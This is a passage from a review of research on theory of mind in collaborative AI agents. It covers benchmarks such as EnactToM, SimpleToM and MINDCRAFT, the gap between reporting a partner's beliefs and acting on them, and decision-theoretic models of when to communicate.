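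Psychologists have evidence that some joint action depends little on theory of mind. Sebanz and colleagues point out that infants start to build and play with others at 12 to 18 months, long before they can answer the Sally-Anne question. Sacheli, Arcangeli and colleagues gave 58 adults an interactive motor task and tests of several abilities. Performance on the joint task was related to people's ability to predict actions, but not to their score on a theory-of-mind test. This evidence supports the critics for tasks like carrying a table, but is of little use for judging what happens when one partner has missed something.

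People may also track beliefs in a simpler way. *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) proposes that people have an efficient but inflexible ability to track "belief-like states" and a more flexible theory of mind that develops later and takes more effort. According to *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues), infants and adults share the efficient system. A robot's list of where each person last saw each object seems closer to this system than to full theory of mind. If so, the proposal is a reason to give robots such lists but keep them simple.

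Heyes (2014) is more sceptical in *Submentalizing*, arguing that general processes such as distraction and interference in memory could explain experiments in which adults seem to represent other people's mental states automatically. In one such task, people are slower to count the dots in a picture if a figure in it can see only some of them, but an arrow in place of the figure has the same effect. Heyes thinks such general processes let people handle many everyday situations without considering mental states. She may be right about what people do automatically, but a helper would still need to know whether its partner saw the screwdriver being moved.

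### People and agents in a shared kitchen

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent's theory of mind helps a team that includes a person. In a version of the game Overcooked, a participant and an agent running on GPT-4o mini made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles. Every 75 steps in a 500-step game, an optional theory-of-mind module had the language model review what had happened, describe the person's habits and plans, and suggest how the agent should adapt.

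Eighty people took part, and 68 provided valid data. Each played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing which agent had it. The researchers divided them into four groups by who could send messages. The table gives the average of each participant's best score.

| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
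| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score in any group. But it raised participants' agreement that the agent understood them by about a third of a standard deviation, and their feeling that they understood the agent by about half as much. When asked how they could tell that the agent understood them, many participants pointed to how well it coordinated with them, for instance by not repeating a task they were already doing.

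Teams scored highest when neither side could send messages and lowest when both could. Most participants who could write to the agent averaged less than one message per game, and they reported that writing messages added to their workload.

Both players could see every object in the kitchen and everything the other did. Neither had private information about the kitchen, so the agent had little reason to track its partner's beliefs. The module described what the person tended to do and did not represent what they had failed to see. These results therefore don't show that tracking a partner's beliefs is useless.

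Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with a fixed, rule-based partner, and its average score rose from 115.5 without the module to 136 with it. They call this a significant improvement, but they ran only ten games per condition and report no statistical test. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four techniques that raise language models' theory-of-mind scores also improve chats with two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. None significantly improved results on tasks such as maths, coding and editing. In emotional support, the best technique raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58. When 100 people ranked the models' replies, they showed no significant preference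 for the enhanced versions.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) reports a clearer benefit in Overcooked. The method gives an agent a learned internal code for its partner, and it raised scores by an average of 17.3 points when the agent played with GPT-5.4, a partner it had not trained with. But *ToM2Vec* notes that such scores don't prove that the agent has a theory of its partner, because the code may only contain information that happens to correlate with the partner's actions. Such information would be enough for many tasks.

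The editorial *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* (Gurney, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues that comes closer to the screwdriver case. People worked with an AI agent to avoid traps in a simulated navigation task, and the agent chose what to tell them. They performed significantly better when the agent used a model of what would be relevant to them than when it used a simpler heuristic. The agent could help by telling its partner something useful, which was hardly possible in a kitchen where both players saw everything.

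### When a belief record is worth having

A simple calculation shows when a record of the partner's beliefs is useful. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner has a false belief that will lead to a mistake, $C$ the cost of that mistake, and $c$ the cost of telling them the truth. An agent without a record can either always tell the partner, at a cost of $c$, or never do so, at an average cost of $pC$. An agent with a perfect record tells the partner only when they are wrong, and only if telling them costs less than the mistake. The record therefore saves, on average,

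$$G=\min(c,\,pC)-p\,\min(c,\,C)$$

A record of the partner's beliefs saves nothing if the partner is never wrong, if telling them takes no effort, or if the mistake is no worse than the effort of telling them. It is therefore useful only when private information, limited communication and serious mistakes occur together. Juneja and colleagues built the household tasks in EnactToM around private information, which was absent from Zhang and colleagues' kitchen.

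Suppose telling the partner takes two seconds. The table gives the average time lost, in seconds, for some invented cases, including one in which the partner is about to drill into a wall without knowing that a cable runs through it.

| Situation | $p$ | $C$ | Never tell | Always tell | Perfect record | Record that misses 1 in 20 false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | 0 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
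| Wrong drawer, close by | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong drawer, in another room | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Drilling into a cable | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

A record of the partner's beliefs saves the most time when the drawer is in another room or the partner is about to drill. But drilling into the cable is hard to undo, so the agent should mention the cable even if its record indicates that the partner already knows. In that case, relying on a record that misses one false belief in twenty is worse than always speaking up. The record is more useful there if the agent can't warn its partner about everything and has to decide what to mention first.

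## Reporting a partner's belief and acting on it

A belief record saves time only if the agent acts on it. An agent may say that its partner doesn't know about the cable in the wall and still let the partner start drilling. *Literal* theory of mind is answering correctly when asked what a partner believes, and *functional* theory of mind is choosing actions that fit what the partner believes. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues introduced the two terms in *Position* (2024) because most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. Psychologists who test people usually assume that someone who can predict another person's behaviour will also use the prediction. The adults in the Director Task didn't always do so, and Riemer and colleagues argue that the assumption is much less safe for language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the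 two kinds the "knowing-doing gap".

### Rock, paper, scissors

To measure literal theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues compare the moves a model predicts for its partner with the moves the partner makes. For functional theory of mind they use *regret*, which is the reward a model misses by not giving the best reply to this particular partner. If the best reply would earn $r_t^*$ in round $t$ and the model earns $r_t$, its regret over $T$ rounds is

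$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^*-r_t)$$

The simplest test is a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, playing paper earns 1 point per round. A model that picks at random earns 0 on average, so its average regret is 1 point per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
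|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 64 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 could predict the partner's move but played little better than chance. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, played almost perfectly but was much worse at prediction. A player can do well in this game without predicting anything, just by noticing that paper keeps winning. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definition of functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit model of the partner. But low regret is therefore weak evidence that a player represents what its partner thinks.

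High regret can also have causes unrelated to the partner's mind. In another test, the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move the partner was about to make. It still had a regret of 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple program, which had to learn everything from experience. The model had nothing left to infer about its partner, so it must have failed to choose the best reply. Its regret fell to 0.10 when the researchers told it to maximize its reward and removed the table of payoffs, which suggests that it had trouble using a long prompt. All of these models are old by now, but for newer ones it still matters whether an agent that acts badly has misjudged its partner or has judged it correctly and planned badly.

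### A can of mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in everyday stories. In one of them, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to judge whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, predict whether she will pay or report it, and, when told that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable. The stories never mention what anyone sees or believes, so the model has to infer that people can't see inside a sealed can.

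The leading models, including GPT-5, were right more than 95% of the time about what the character knew. But for several of them, including GPT-5, accuracy was at least 30% lower on predicting what the character would do. Of the 21 models, only o1-preview scored above 80% on behaviour. GPT-4o-mini scored 93% on what the character knew, 41% on what she would do and 22% on whether her action was reasonable. The last two scores are below the 50% that guessing would give, so the model was systematically wrong. It tended to predict what Mary, who didn't know about the mould, would do if she did know, which is an egocentric error.

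Guo and colleagues report that accuracy on behaviour rose by 30 points or more when the prompt included the model's own answer about what the character knew. The models could evidently use that answer when it was supplied, but often didn't work it out unprompted. Still, in all three questions the model comments on a story in which it has no part. Even predicting what Mary will do counts as literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definition. A test of functional theory of mind requires the model to do something itself.

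### Household tasks with private facts

EnactToM, the benchmark by Juneja and colleagues, does this in a simulated house. In each task, two to four agents must get the house into a certain state, such as having a picture frame on a particular cabinet and the fridge open. Every task bars agents from some rooms and limits how many messages they can send. In 57% of tasks, agents can message only certain teammates. Each agent receives a few private facts, such as which cabinet is the right one, but no advice about whom to share them with. Half the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the other half the agents also have private aims.

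A task's goal combines physical conditions with the knowledge operators described earlier. For example, it may require that the bowl is on the table and that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this. Only the physical conditions determine whether the team succeeds. The knowledge conditions become questions that the agents answer after the episode, such as what agent 2 would report about a cabinet. EnactToM therefore measures functional and literal theory of mind in the same episodes.

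A coding agent writes the tasks, which must then pass several checks. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the whole goal. Like the planner of Muise and colleagues, it treats what an agent knows as a set of yes-or-no facts, and every message in its plan uses up part of the sender's allowance. Two language models then judge the quality of the task. Finally, agents attempt the task with all private facts shared. If they fail, Juneja and colleagues reject the task, because the difficulty must come from something other than differences in what the agents know, such as finding or moving objects. Without this last check, 51% of the tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information.

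The researchers ran each of seven models three times on every task. They emphasize a strict measure that counts a task as solved only if all three runs succeed, because they regard one success in three as luck. Every model scored 0% by this measure on the hard half of the benchmark. The same models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average, and the best, Gemini-Pro, answered 63.3% correctly.

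### The wrong cabinet

In one failed episode, three agents have to put a picture frame on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows that this is the right cabinet but isn't allowed to enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in the closet but isn't allowed to enter the closet. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but knows neither fact.

| Turn | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agent 0 looks for objects and sends no message |
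| 5 | Agent 1 asks agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40, which is a guess |
| 10 | Agent 2 puts the frame on cabinet 40 |
| 13 | Agent 1 tells agent 2 that all the goals are complete |
| 16 | Agent 0 asks agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, too late to help |

Agent 0 should have told a partner about cabinet 43 at the start. To see the need, it only had to notice that neither partner knew which cabinet was right. By turn 13, its partners had gone from not knowing to falsely believing that the frame was where it belonged.

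Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 of them to this kind of breakdown in coordination. In seven, an agent held back a fact until a partner had acted on a wrong guess, as agent 0 did. In eight, an agent did something useful but never made sure a teammate knew. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. One agent, for instance, tried to tell an unreachable teammate which table to use, then sent a less important fact to the teammate it could reach. Other agents asked partners to act in rooms the partners couldn't enter, or gave away or mishandled their own private aims.

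Some of these labels describe what happened without explaining why the team failed. In one example, an agent opens a fridge and never tells anyone. The team gets credit for the open fridge whether or not anyone knows about it, and near the end of the episode the same agent reports that the team still needs to find a bottle. The missing bottle may well be why the task failed. In another example, an agent closes a fridge that the team is supposed to leave open, because its private aim is to close it. The researchers count this as sabotage that ignores how teammates will respond, but the agent could equally have been following its instructions.

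Changing the private facts gives better evidence that communication is the problem. When the researchers let these facts include instructions about whom to ask and what to pass on, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Deciding who needs to know what is therefore part of the difficulty, though more than half of the attempts still failed with such instructions.

### Can they say it but not do it?

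Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. Their main comparison exaggerates this gap because it uses a strict score for tasks, which requires success three times in a row, but an average score for belief questions. Gemini-Pro solved 6.7% of the hard tasks in an average run. If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 3,300, so a strict score of zero would be almost certain. The models' scores on the belief questions also fall under the strict measure, from an average of 45.0% to 16.4%.

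The next table uses the average over single runs for both abilities. Some runs of the last three models are missing because of technical problems, and the missing runs count as failures.

| Model | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
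| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the hard tasks, every model did much better on the belief questions than on the tasks themselves. On the standard tasks, the average scores for the two were almost equal, and both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions. At least 11.7% of Gemini-Pro's standard runs must have succeeded even though its answers about its partners' knowledge were wrong. This can happen because success depends only on the state of the house, which a team can sometimes get right without anyone keeping track of who knows what. The answers also have to follow a rigid format, so some may have been marked wrong because of formatting errors.

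The standard and hard sets each contain 150 tasks, but the results suggest that only 40 per set were scored. The appendix doesn't give the number. However, the strict scores are all multiples of 2.5%, those for the two kinds of task match 22 cooperative tasks and 18 with private aims, and the standard errors fit 40 tasks with three runs each. With 40 tasks, a strict score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Gemini-Pro scored higher at acting than at reporting on the standard tasks, but the difference is 1.9 standard errors and could be due to chance. The table therefore doesn't establish that Gemini-Pro acts better than it reports, nor does it support the opposite claim for these tasks.

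How Juneja and colleagues made the tasks probably widens the gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them on the hard set. Of the earlier tasks given to the coding agent as examples, certain models had failed 90% for the hard set and 80% for the standard set. According to the appendix, a new task also entered the benchmark only if the model used to check it failed with partial information and succeeded with full information. Both steps select tasks on which models act badly, but nothing selected for belief questions that models answer badly. All seven models answered more belief questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard set. The researchers discuss the fall in task success but not this rise. Agents can answer "unknown", and if that was the right answer more often on the hard set, a model that tends to give it would score higher there without tracking its partners' beliefs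 any better.

Selection can't fully explain the drop in success rates, however. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were among the models whose failures served as examples, but the Gemini models, whose success rates fell the most, were not. The hard tasks must therefore be hard for models in general.

A team must also get more things right to solve a task than to answer a question. If a team has to make six separate judgements about who knows what, and gets each one right 63% of the time, it will get all six right in about 6% of its attempts, close to Gemini-Pro's success rate on the hard tasks. The published scores don't show how many such judgements a task involves, but a large difference between the two percentages doesn't by itself mean that a model can report a partner's beliefs but fails to act on them.

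When a model answers a question about its partners' beliefs correctly but did not act suitably, the answer does not show when the model knew. The questions come at the end, after the model has seen every message and every mistake. Agent 0 could easily report then that its partners had the wrong cabinet in mind, even if it had not considered what they knew at turn 4, when telling them would have helped.

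### When the question changes the action

Asking a model what its partner believes before it acts can change what it does next, so this order, which many tests use, may not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues showed this with a version of the Director Task in which a partition hides the largest of several numbered blocks from a director on the far side of the table. The director asks the model to move the largest block, meaning the largest one he can see. In half of the prompts, the model must first list the blocks the director can see. The other half are identical except that they omit this question. Each model saw 160 scenes five times under each condition.

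The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the hidden block. In the last column, the prompt also states that the director doesn't know about blocks he can't see, and that his words refer only to blocks he can see.

| Model | Without the question | With the question | With the question and the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
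| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | – |

Asking the question made the six GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often and Qwen 17 points more often, but it had no clear effect on the last two models. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra only with the question, and it almost never chose the hidden block.

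GPT-5.6 Terra's results show that a test without a baseline can mislead. Without the question, Terra chose the hidden block less than 4% of the time. With the question, about 83% of its replies listed the visible blocks correctly and then chose the hidden one. A researcher who saw only the second set of replies would conclude that Terra knows what the director sees but can't use that knowledge.

Guo and colleagues think that asking the model about the director's view changes how it interprets the request that follows. Survey researchers have found a similar effect in people. When an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about someone's relationship and one about their life as a whole, people tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have already covered it. Likewise, a model that has just described the director's view may take "which number will you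 move?" as a question about its own view.

Several results fit this explanation. When the researchers asked which block the director *meant*, the visibility question raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 points. When they asked which number the director *wanted* the model to move, the six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 76 points less often than with the original wording. Asking how many blocks were on the table, instead of which ones the director could see, had little effect on the GPT models, so answering just any question first doesn't produce the effect. The most direct evidence is Qwen's written reasoning. In 318 of the 334 replies in which it chose the hidden block after the visibility question, Qwen wrote that the director couldn't see that block. But such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its choice.

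The added statement in the last column nearly eliminates the egocentric error for the GPT models and Qwen. People in the original Director Task could learn from the procedure that hidden objects weren't part of the game, whereas the basic prompt explains only when the director can see a block. Part of what looked like an egocentric error was therefore a reasonable reading of an unclear request. With the statement added, the six GPT models picked the right block in 53% to 96% of replies, and in most of their remaining errors they chose the visible block with the largest *number* on it. Whenever Muse Glimmer still chose the hidden block, it had also listed that block as visible, so it had misjudged the sightline.

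Asking first can also help. In the similar test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues described earlier, the same question raised models' rate of correct choices from 12% to 59%. Guo and colleagues can't say which difference between the two designs explains the opposite results. Since the effect can go either way, researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment and have to run the same test without the question.

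The results of EnactToM need a different explanation. Its agents receive the belief questions only after the episode, with an instruction not to propose any more actions, so the questions can't have influenced what they did, and the task scores are already a baseline without the questions. In Guo and colleagues' test, by contrast, the visibility question had an effect even when it came after the request, because the model read both before replying.

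Some of the private facts may still have had a similar influence. For example, the instructions for writing tasks recommend telling an agent that by the end it must be confident a teammate knows a certain stand is open. An agent that uses one of its few messages for this does as it was told, but the message doesn't help meet the physical conditions that decide whether the task counts as solved.

### Two cabinets and no conversation

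Asking a model a question can influence its action, so researchers can ask a separate copy of the model instead. Yin and colleagues did this in a small planning study with GPT-6 Astra. They made two videos in which an observer sees two objects put into different cabinets. The partner sees only one object put away, a different one in each video. The observer and the partner must then each collect one object at the same time, without talking. According to the instructions, the partner will go to the object it saw, so the observer should go to the other cabinet.

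In separate calls, Astra correctly located both objects and predicted that the partner would go to a different cabinet in each video. But when the researchers asked it only for a plan, it sent the observer to the same cabinet in both videos. In one of them, the partner was going to that cabinet too.

The two plans, which nobody carried out, illustrate the gap but don't show how often it occurs. Astra answered SpatialToM's collaboration questions correctly when it had a complete written record, so it can evidently combine a prediction with a choice when a question spells out the steps. In the planning study, however, it had to recognize for itself that the partner's view mattered.

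The same method could show what agent 0 knew about its partners. Researchers could pause an EnactToM episode at turn 4, ask a copy of the agent whether its partners know which cabinet to use, and let the original continue without seeing the question. If the copy answered correctly and the original still sent no message, the agent would have failed to use something it could work out. An incorrect answer would mean that the agent had modeled its partners incorrectly.

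## Dialogue between partners who see different things

When an agent works out that its partner lacks a fact, it usually has to tell the partner. The agents in EnactToM often failed at this step, either by withholding a fact or by sending it to a teammate who couldn't use it. How much a speaker needs to say depends on *common ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for the knowledge that people in a conversation assume they share. Speakers can spell out less when they have more common ground.

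Something is common ground between two partners only if each believes that the other knows about it and knows that this knowledge is shared. Suppose Sally and a robot both know about a book in the hall, but Sally saw it through a window and doesn't know whether the robot has seen it. The book is not yet common ground. She can't just ask for "the book", because the robot might not know which one she means.

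A record of Sally's beliefs helps a robot interpret what she says. Suppose Sally saw a book on the kitchen table at breakfast, and Anne put another on the hall table while Sally was out. When Sally asks for "the book on the table", the robot finds two candidates in its own map but only the kitchen book in its record of her beliefs. The Director Task also requires ruling out objects, but based on what the director can see now rather than what the speaker saw earlier.

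The robot can use the same record to choose what to tell Sally. If it wants her to bring the book from the hall, "the other book" will puzzle her, so it first has to tell her there is a second one.

The robot can also use the record to decide whether to ask. Suppose it lost sight of Sally for a while and estimates a 30% chance that she passed through the hall and means the book there. Fetching the wrong book wastes 40 seconds, and asking takes 5. Fetching the more likely book without asking would waste 12 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If the chance were only 10%, the average loss would be 4 seconds, and the robot should fetch the book without asking.

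### What players believe about each other

*MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) studied how people build common ground while they work. Pairs of players had to make a particular kind of block in Minecraft by hitting or stacking other blocks. In most games, each player had only part of the recipe and tools that worked on only some of the blocks. Players saw the world from their own character's position and could communicate only by typing. The researchers recorded 100 games, which averaged about seven minutes.

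Every 75 seconds the game paused for each player to answer three questions, each paired with a question for their partner. For example, one player said whether they knew how to make yellow wool, while the other said whether they thought their partner knew. The data therefore contain players' own reports of their beliefs, whereas most earlier studies relied on outsiders' guesses. Bara and colleagues count each pair of matching answers as common ground. This is a looser standard than Clark's, since two players can give matching answers without either realizing they agree.

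Players agreed about 80% of the time on which blocks they had already made, and this hardly changed during a game. Agreement on what a partner was currently making started at around 12% and rose to over 60%. When players disagreed about this, they had exchanged fewer messages beforehand. Both players could see a finished block, but they could tell little about a partner's plan from a half-finished one, so they had to talk about it.

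The researchers then trained neural networks to take one player's place and predict the partner's answers from the video, the messages and that player's part of the recipe. Two years later, *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) added 60 games and labelled each message by its purpose, such as asking a question or giving an instruction. The table shows the best F1 scores, out of 100.

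| Question about the partner | People | 2021 model | 2023 model, no labels | 2023 model, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have they made this block? | 67 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Do they know how to make it? | 58 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| What are they making now? | 46 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 14.9 |

The labels helped on every question. With them, the model did as well as people on the second question, but people were often wrong about what their partner knew. The networks were small and trained on few games, so the models' scores are mainly of historical interest. The human scores are still useful because they show how much partners misjudge each other even when they can talk freely.

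The 2023 study also tested whether the model could predict which recipe steps were missing from each player's copy. It scored between 71 and 75 for the partner's copy but only about 20 for its own player's. Bara and colleagues conclude that each partner should point out what the other seems to be missing and ask about their own gaps.

That is sensible advice, but the two scores aren't comparable. The model has to consider every possible link between two materials to find its own gaps, but it only has to decide which of the steps it already knows are missing from its partner's knowledge to find the partner's. If the partner lacked half of those steps, a program that always answered "missing" would score 67. Adding predictions of the partner's mental states raised the score from 71.3 to at most 75.0, so explicit theory of mind made a fairly small difference.

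### Speaking to close a gap

*Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MindDial, a method that uses an estimate of the partner's beliefs to choose what to say. Before each message, a language model writes its own current answer to the problem and its estimate of the partner's answer. It then composes a message meant to resolve the difference. For example, if Alice thinks the person they are looking for is Joe Smith but believes Bob thinks it is Joe Davis, she says, "No, Smith."

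In the main test, two agents each have a private list of friends, with details such as their schools, and must find the one friend on both lists. The table gives the percentage of games in which they succeeded.

| Model | No estimates | Own answer only | Partner's answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 36.3 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 24.3 |
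| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 76.0 |

GPT-3.5 more than doubled its success rate with both estimates, though more than half of the gain came from writing down its own answer. GPT-4 gained one percentage point with both estimates and lost five when it wrote down only the partner's answer. The percentages are consistent with 300 games per setting, so GPT-4's gain would be three games. An agent that already keeps track of the conversation apparently has little need to write down the estimates. When 16 students played with GPT-3.5, they succeeded in 62.5% of games with the estimates and 57.1% without. Those figures match five out of eight games and four out of seven, so they provide almost no evidence that the estimates affected success. The students did enjoy the games with the estimates more.

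MindDial relies on its language model to find a message that closes the gap between the partners' beliefs. *Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023; later versions with Maayan Shvo) takes a more explicit approach. The system stores its own beliefs, goals and intentions, and those it attributes to its users, as logical formulas. It treats speech like any other action, except that speech changes what someone knows or intends, so a planning program can work out whom to ask and what to ask them.

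In the main example, a user asks Eva whether there are any Covid vaccination centres nearby. A literal answer would be "yes". Eva infers that the user wants to go there and get vaccinated, so it names a pharmacy and gives directions. If it estimates the probability of this intention at less than 60%, it checks with the user.

Eva then looks for obstacles to the user's plan. The pharmacy might have run out of vaccine, so Eva asks the pharmacy, because it believes the pharmacy knows. The user might not be eligible, so Eva asks how old they are. When the user asks why, Eva checks its own plan for the goal that led to the question and explains that it is checking eligibility. The user is 45, an age at which only essential workers qualify, so Eva asks about their occupation, which it would have had no reason to ask a 60-year-old.

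This dialogue illustrates what the system can do but doesn't show how often it infers the right plan. People must also describe the relevant actions and rules in Eva's formal language. Like the agents with their lists of friends, Eva and its user differ in what they know rather than in what they can see from where they stand. A robot would need to add a record of beliefs based on who can see what before it could plan what to say in this way.

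### What a message is worth

A robot with little time also has to decide whether a fact is worth mentioning. *Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026) proposes valuing a message by the decision it changes. In one of the planned simulations, an observer with an overhead camera can see a target but can't move it, a picker can put the target in a basket, and a carrier can take the basket to the goal. They communicate in ordinary sentences, without coordinates or maps. The picker needs to know that the target is behind the red tree. The carrier doesn't, but it needs to know whether the basket is loaded.

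Suppose delivering a loaded basket is worth 10, delivering an empty one is worth nothing, and waiting to check the basket is worth 6. The carrier thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the basket is loaded, so leaving has an expected value of 9, and the carrier is about to leave. Then the picker reports that the target fell out. The carrier lowers that probability to 0.1, which reduces the expected value of leaving to 1, so it waits.

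Jian defines the value of evidence $e$ to a recipient with belief $b$ as

$$\Delta(e\mid b)=\max_a Q(\tau(b,e),a)-\max_a Q(b,a)$$

where $\tau(b,e)$ is the recipient's belief after hearing the evidence and $Q$ is the team's expected return from action $a$. In the example this is 6 − 9 = −3. By this formula the report did harm, although it prevented a wasted trip. The formula subtracts the value of the best action under the old belief, but that 9 was never really on offer, because it depended on the basket probably being loaded. To find out what the message achieved, we have to judge both actions by the new belief. Waiting is then worth 6 and departing 1, so the report gained 5.

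Jian's procedure for choosing actions avoids this problem. A robot uses its own belief and its model of the recipient to score both sending a message and staying silent. If the picker also gives a loaded basket a probability of 0.1, it expects a return of 1 if it stays silent and the carrier leaves, and 6 if it speaks and the carrier waits. It therefore values the message at 5, minus the penalty for speaking. The error is in the printed definition, and a robot that followed the procedure would still report the drop.

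The two calculations agree on average. Suppose the picker always reports what happened, and a report of successful loading makes the carrier certain. The carrier's initial belief of 0.9 then implies that it expects a report of a drop one time in nine. The printed formula gives −3 for a drop report and 10 − 9 = 1 for a success report, which averages to 0.56. Judged by the new belief, the drop report gains 5 and the success report gains nothing because the carrier was leaving anyway, which also averages to 0.56. The printed formula is therefore suitable for deciding whether to ask a question, when the answer is still unknown, but not for deciding whether to pass on a particular piece of bad news.

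The picker's model of its partner also matters when it compares sending the message with staying silent. If the picker is sure that the carrier saw the drop, it expects the carrier to wait anyway, so the message adds nothing. If it thinks there is an even chance that the carrier saw the drop, silence is worth 3.5 and the message adds 2.5.

Jian also has the recipient treat messages as testimony that may be wrong. The recipient mixes what a message implies with a flat distribution over the possibilities, giving the message a weight $\kappa$ that reflects how reliable such messages have been. For the basket, which is either loaded or empty, this multiplies the odds that it is loaded by $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$.

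| Reliability $\kappa$ of the report | Probability that the basket is loaded | Value of departing | Carrier's choice | Gain from the report | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.5 | depart | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | wait | 1 | −3 |
| 0.976 | 0.1 | 1 | wait | 5 | −3 |

In the first row, the report makes the carrier less confident but has no value, because the carrier still leaves. A picker that knows the carrier doesn't trust it much would do better to ask the carrier to look in the basket.

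Jian has not yet run the full experiments. In a scripted run, the simulated robots completed two deliveries, which shows that they can pick, load and carry, but Jian has yet to add the belief and dialogue components. In one planned test, Jian will replay a dropped handoff twice from the same moment, letting the report change the carrier's belief in only one replay, to see whether the carrier leaves with an empty basket.

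*Embodied multi-agent coordination by aligning world models through dialogue* (2026), which Jian reviews, found that dialogue can reduce conflicts between agents' actions while making the agents less successful at the task.

### Looking or asking

A robot that isn't sure what its partner means can sometimes find out by looking around. *Who Sees What?* (Annese, Patania and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model chooses well between looking and asking. In its version of the Director Task, a stationary Director asks for an object, and a Matcher can walk between locations, open containers, ask questions or take something. Each sees only their own location and the ones next to it. OpenAI's o3-mini played both roles and received text descriptions, not images.

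The table compares the Matcher with a planning program in the five scenarios most informative about this choice. "Right first time" is the percentage of the five trials in which the Matcher took the correct object first.

| Scenario | What the two can see | Planner: steps / questions | Matcher: steps / questions | Right first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Only the Director sees the target | 2 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 100 |
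| Distractor | The Matcher sees a similar object, the Director sees the target | 2 / 0 | 4.6 / 2 | 40 |
| Not That | The Matcher sees a similar object, the Director sees both | 3 / 1 | 5.8 / 1.8 | 0 |
| Far | Both see both, and the Matcher is nearer the wrong one | 3 / 1 | 4.4 / 1.6 | 20 |
| Near | Both see both, and the Matcher is nearer the target | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 100 |

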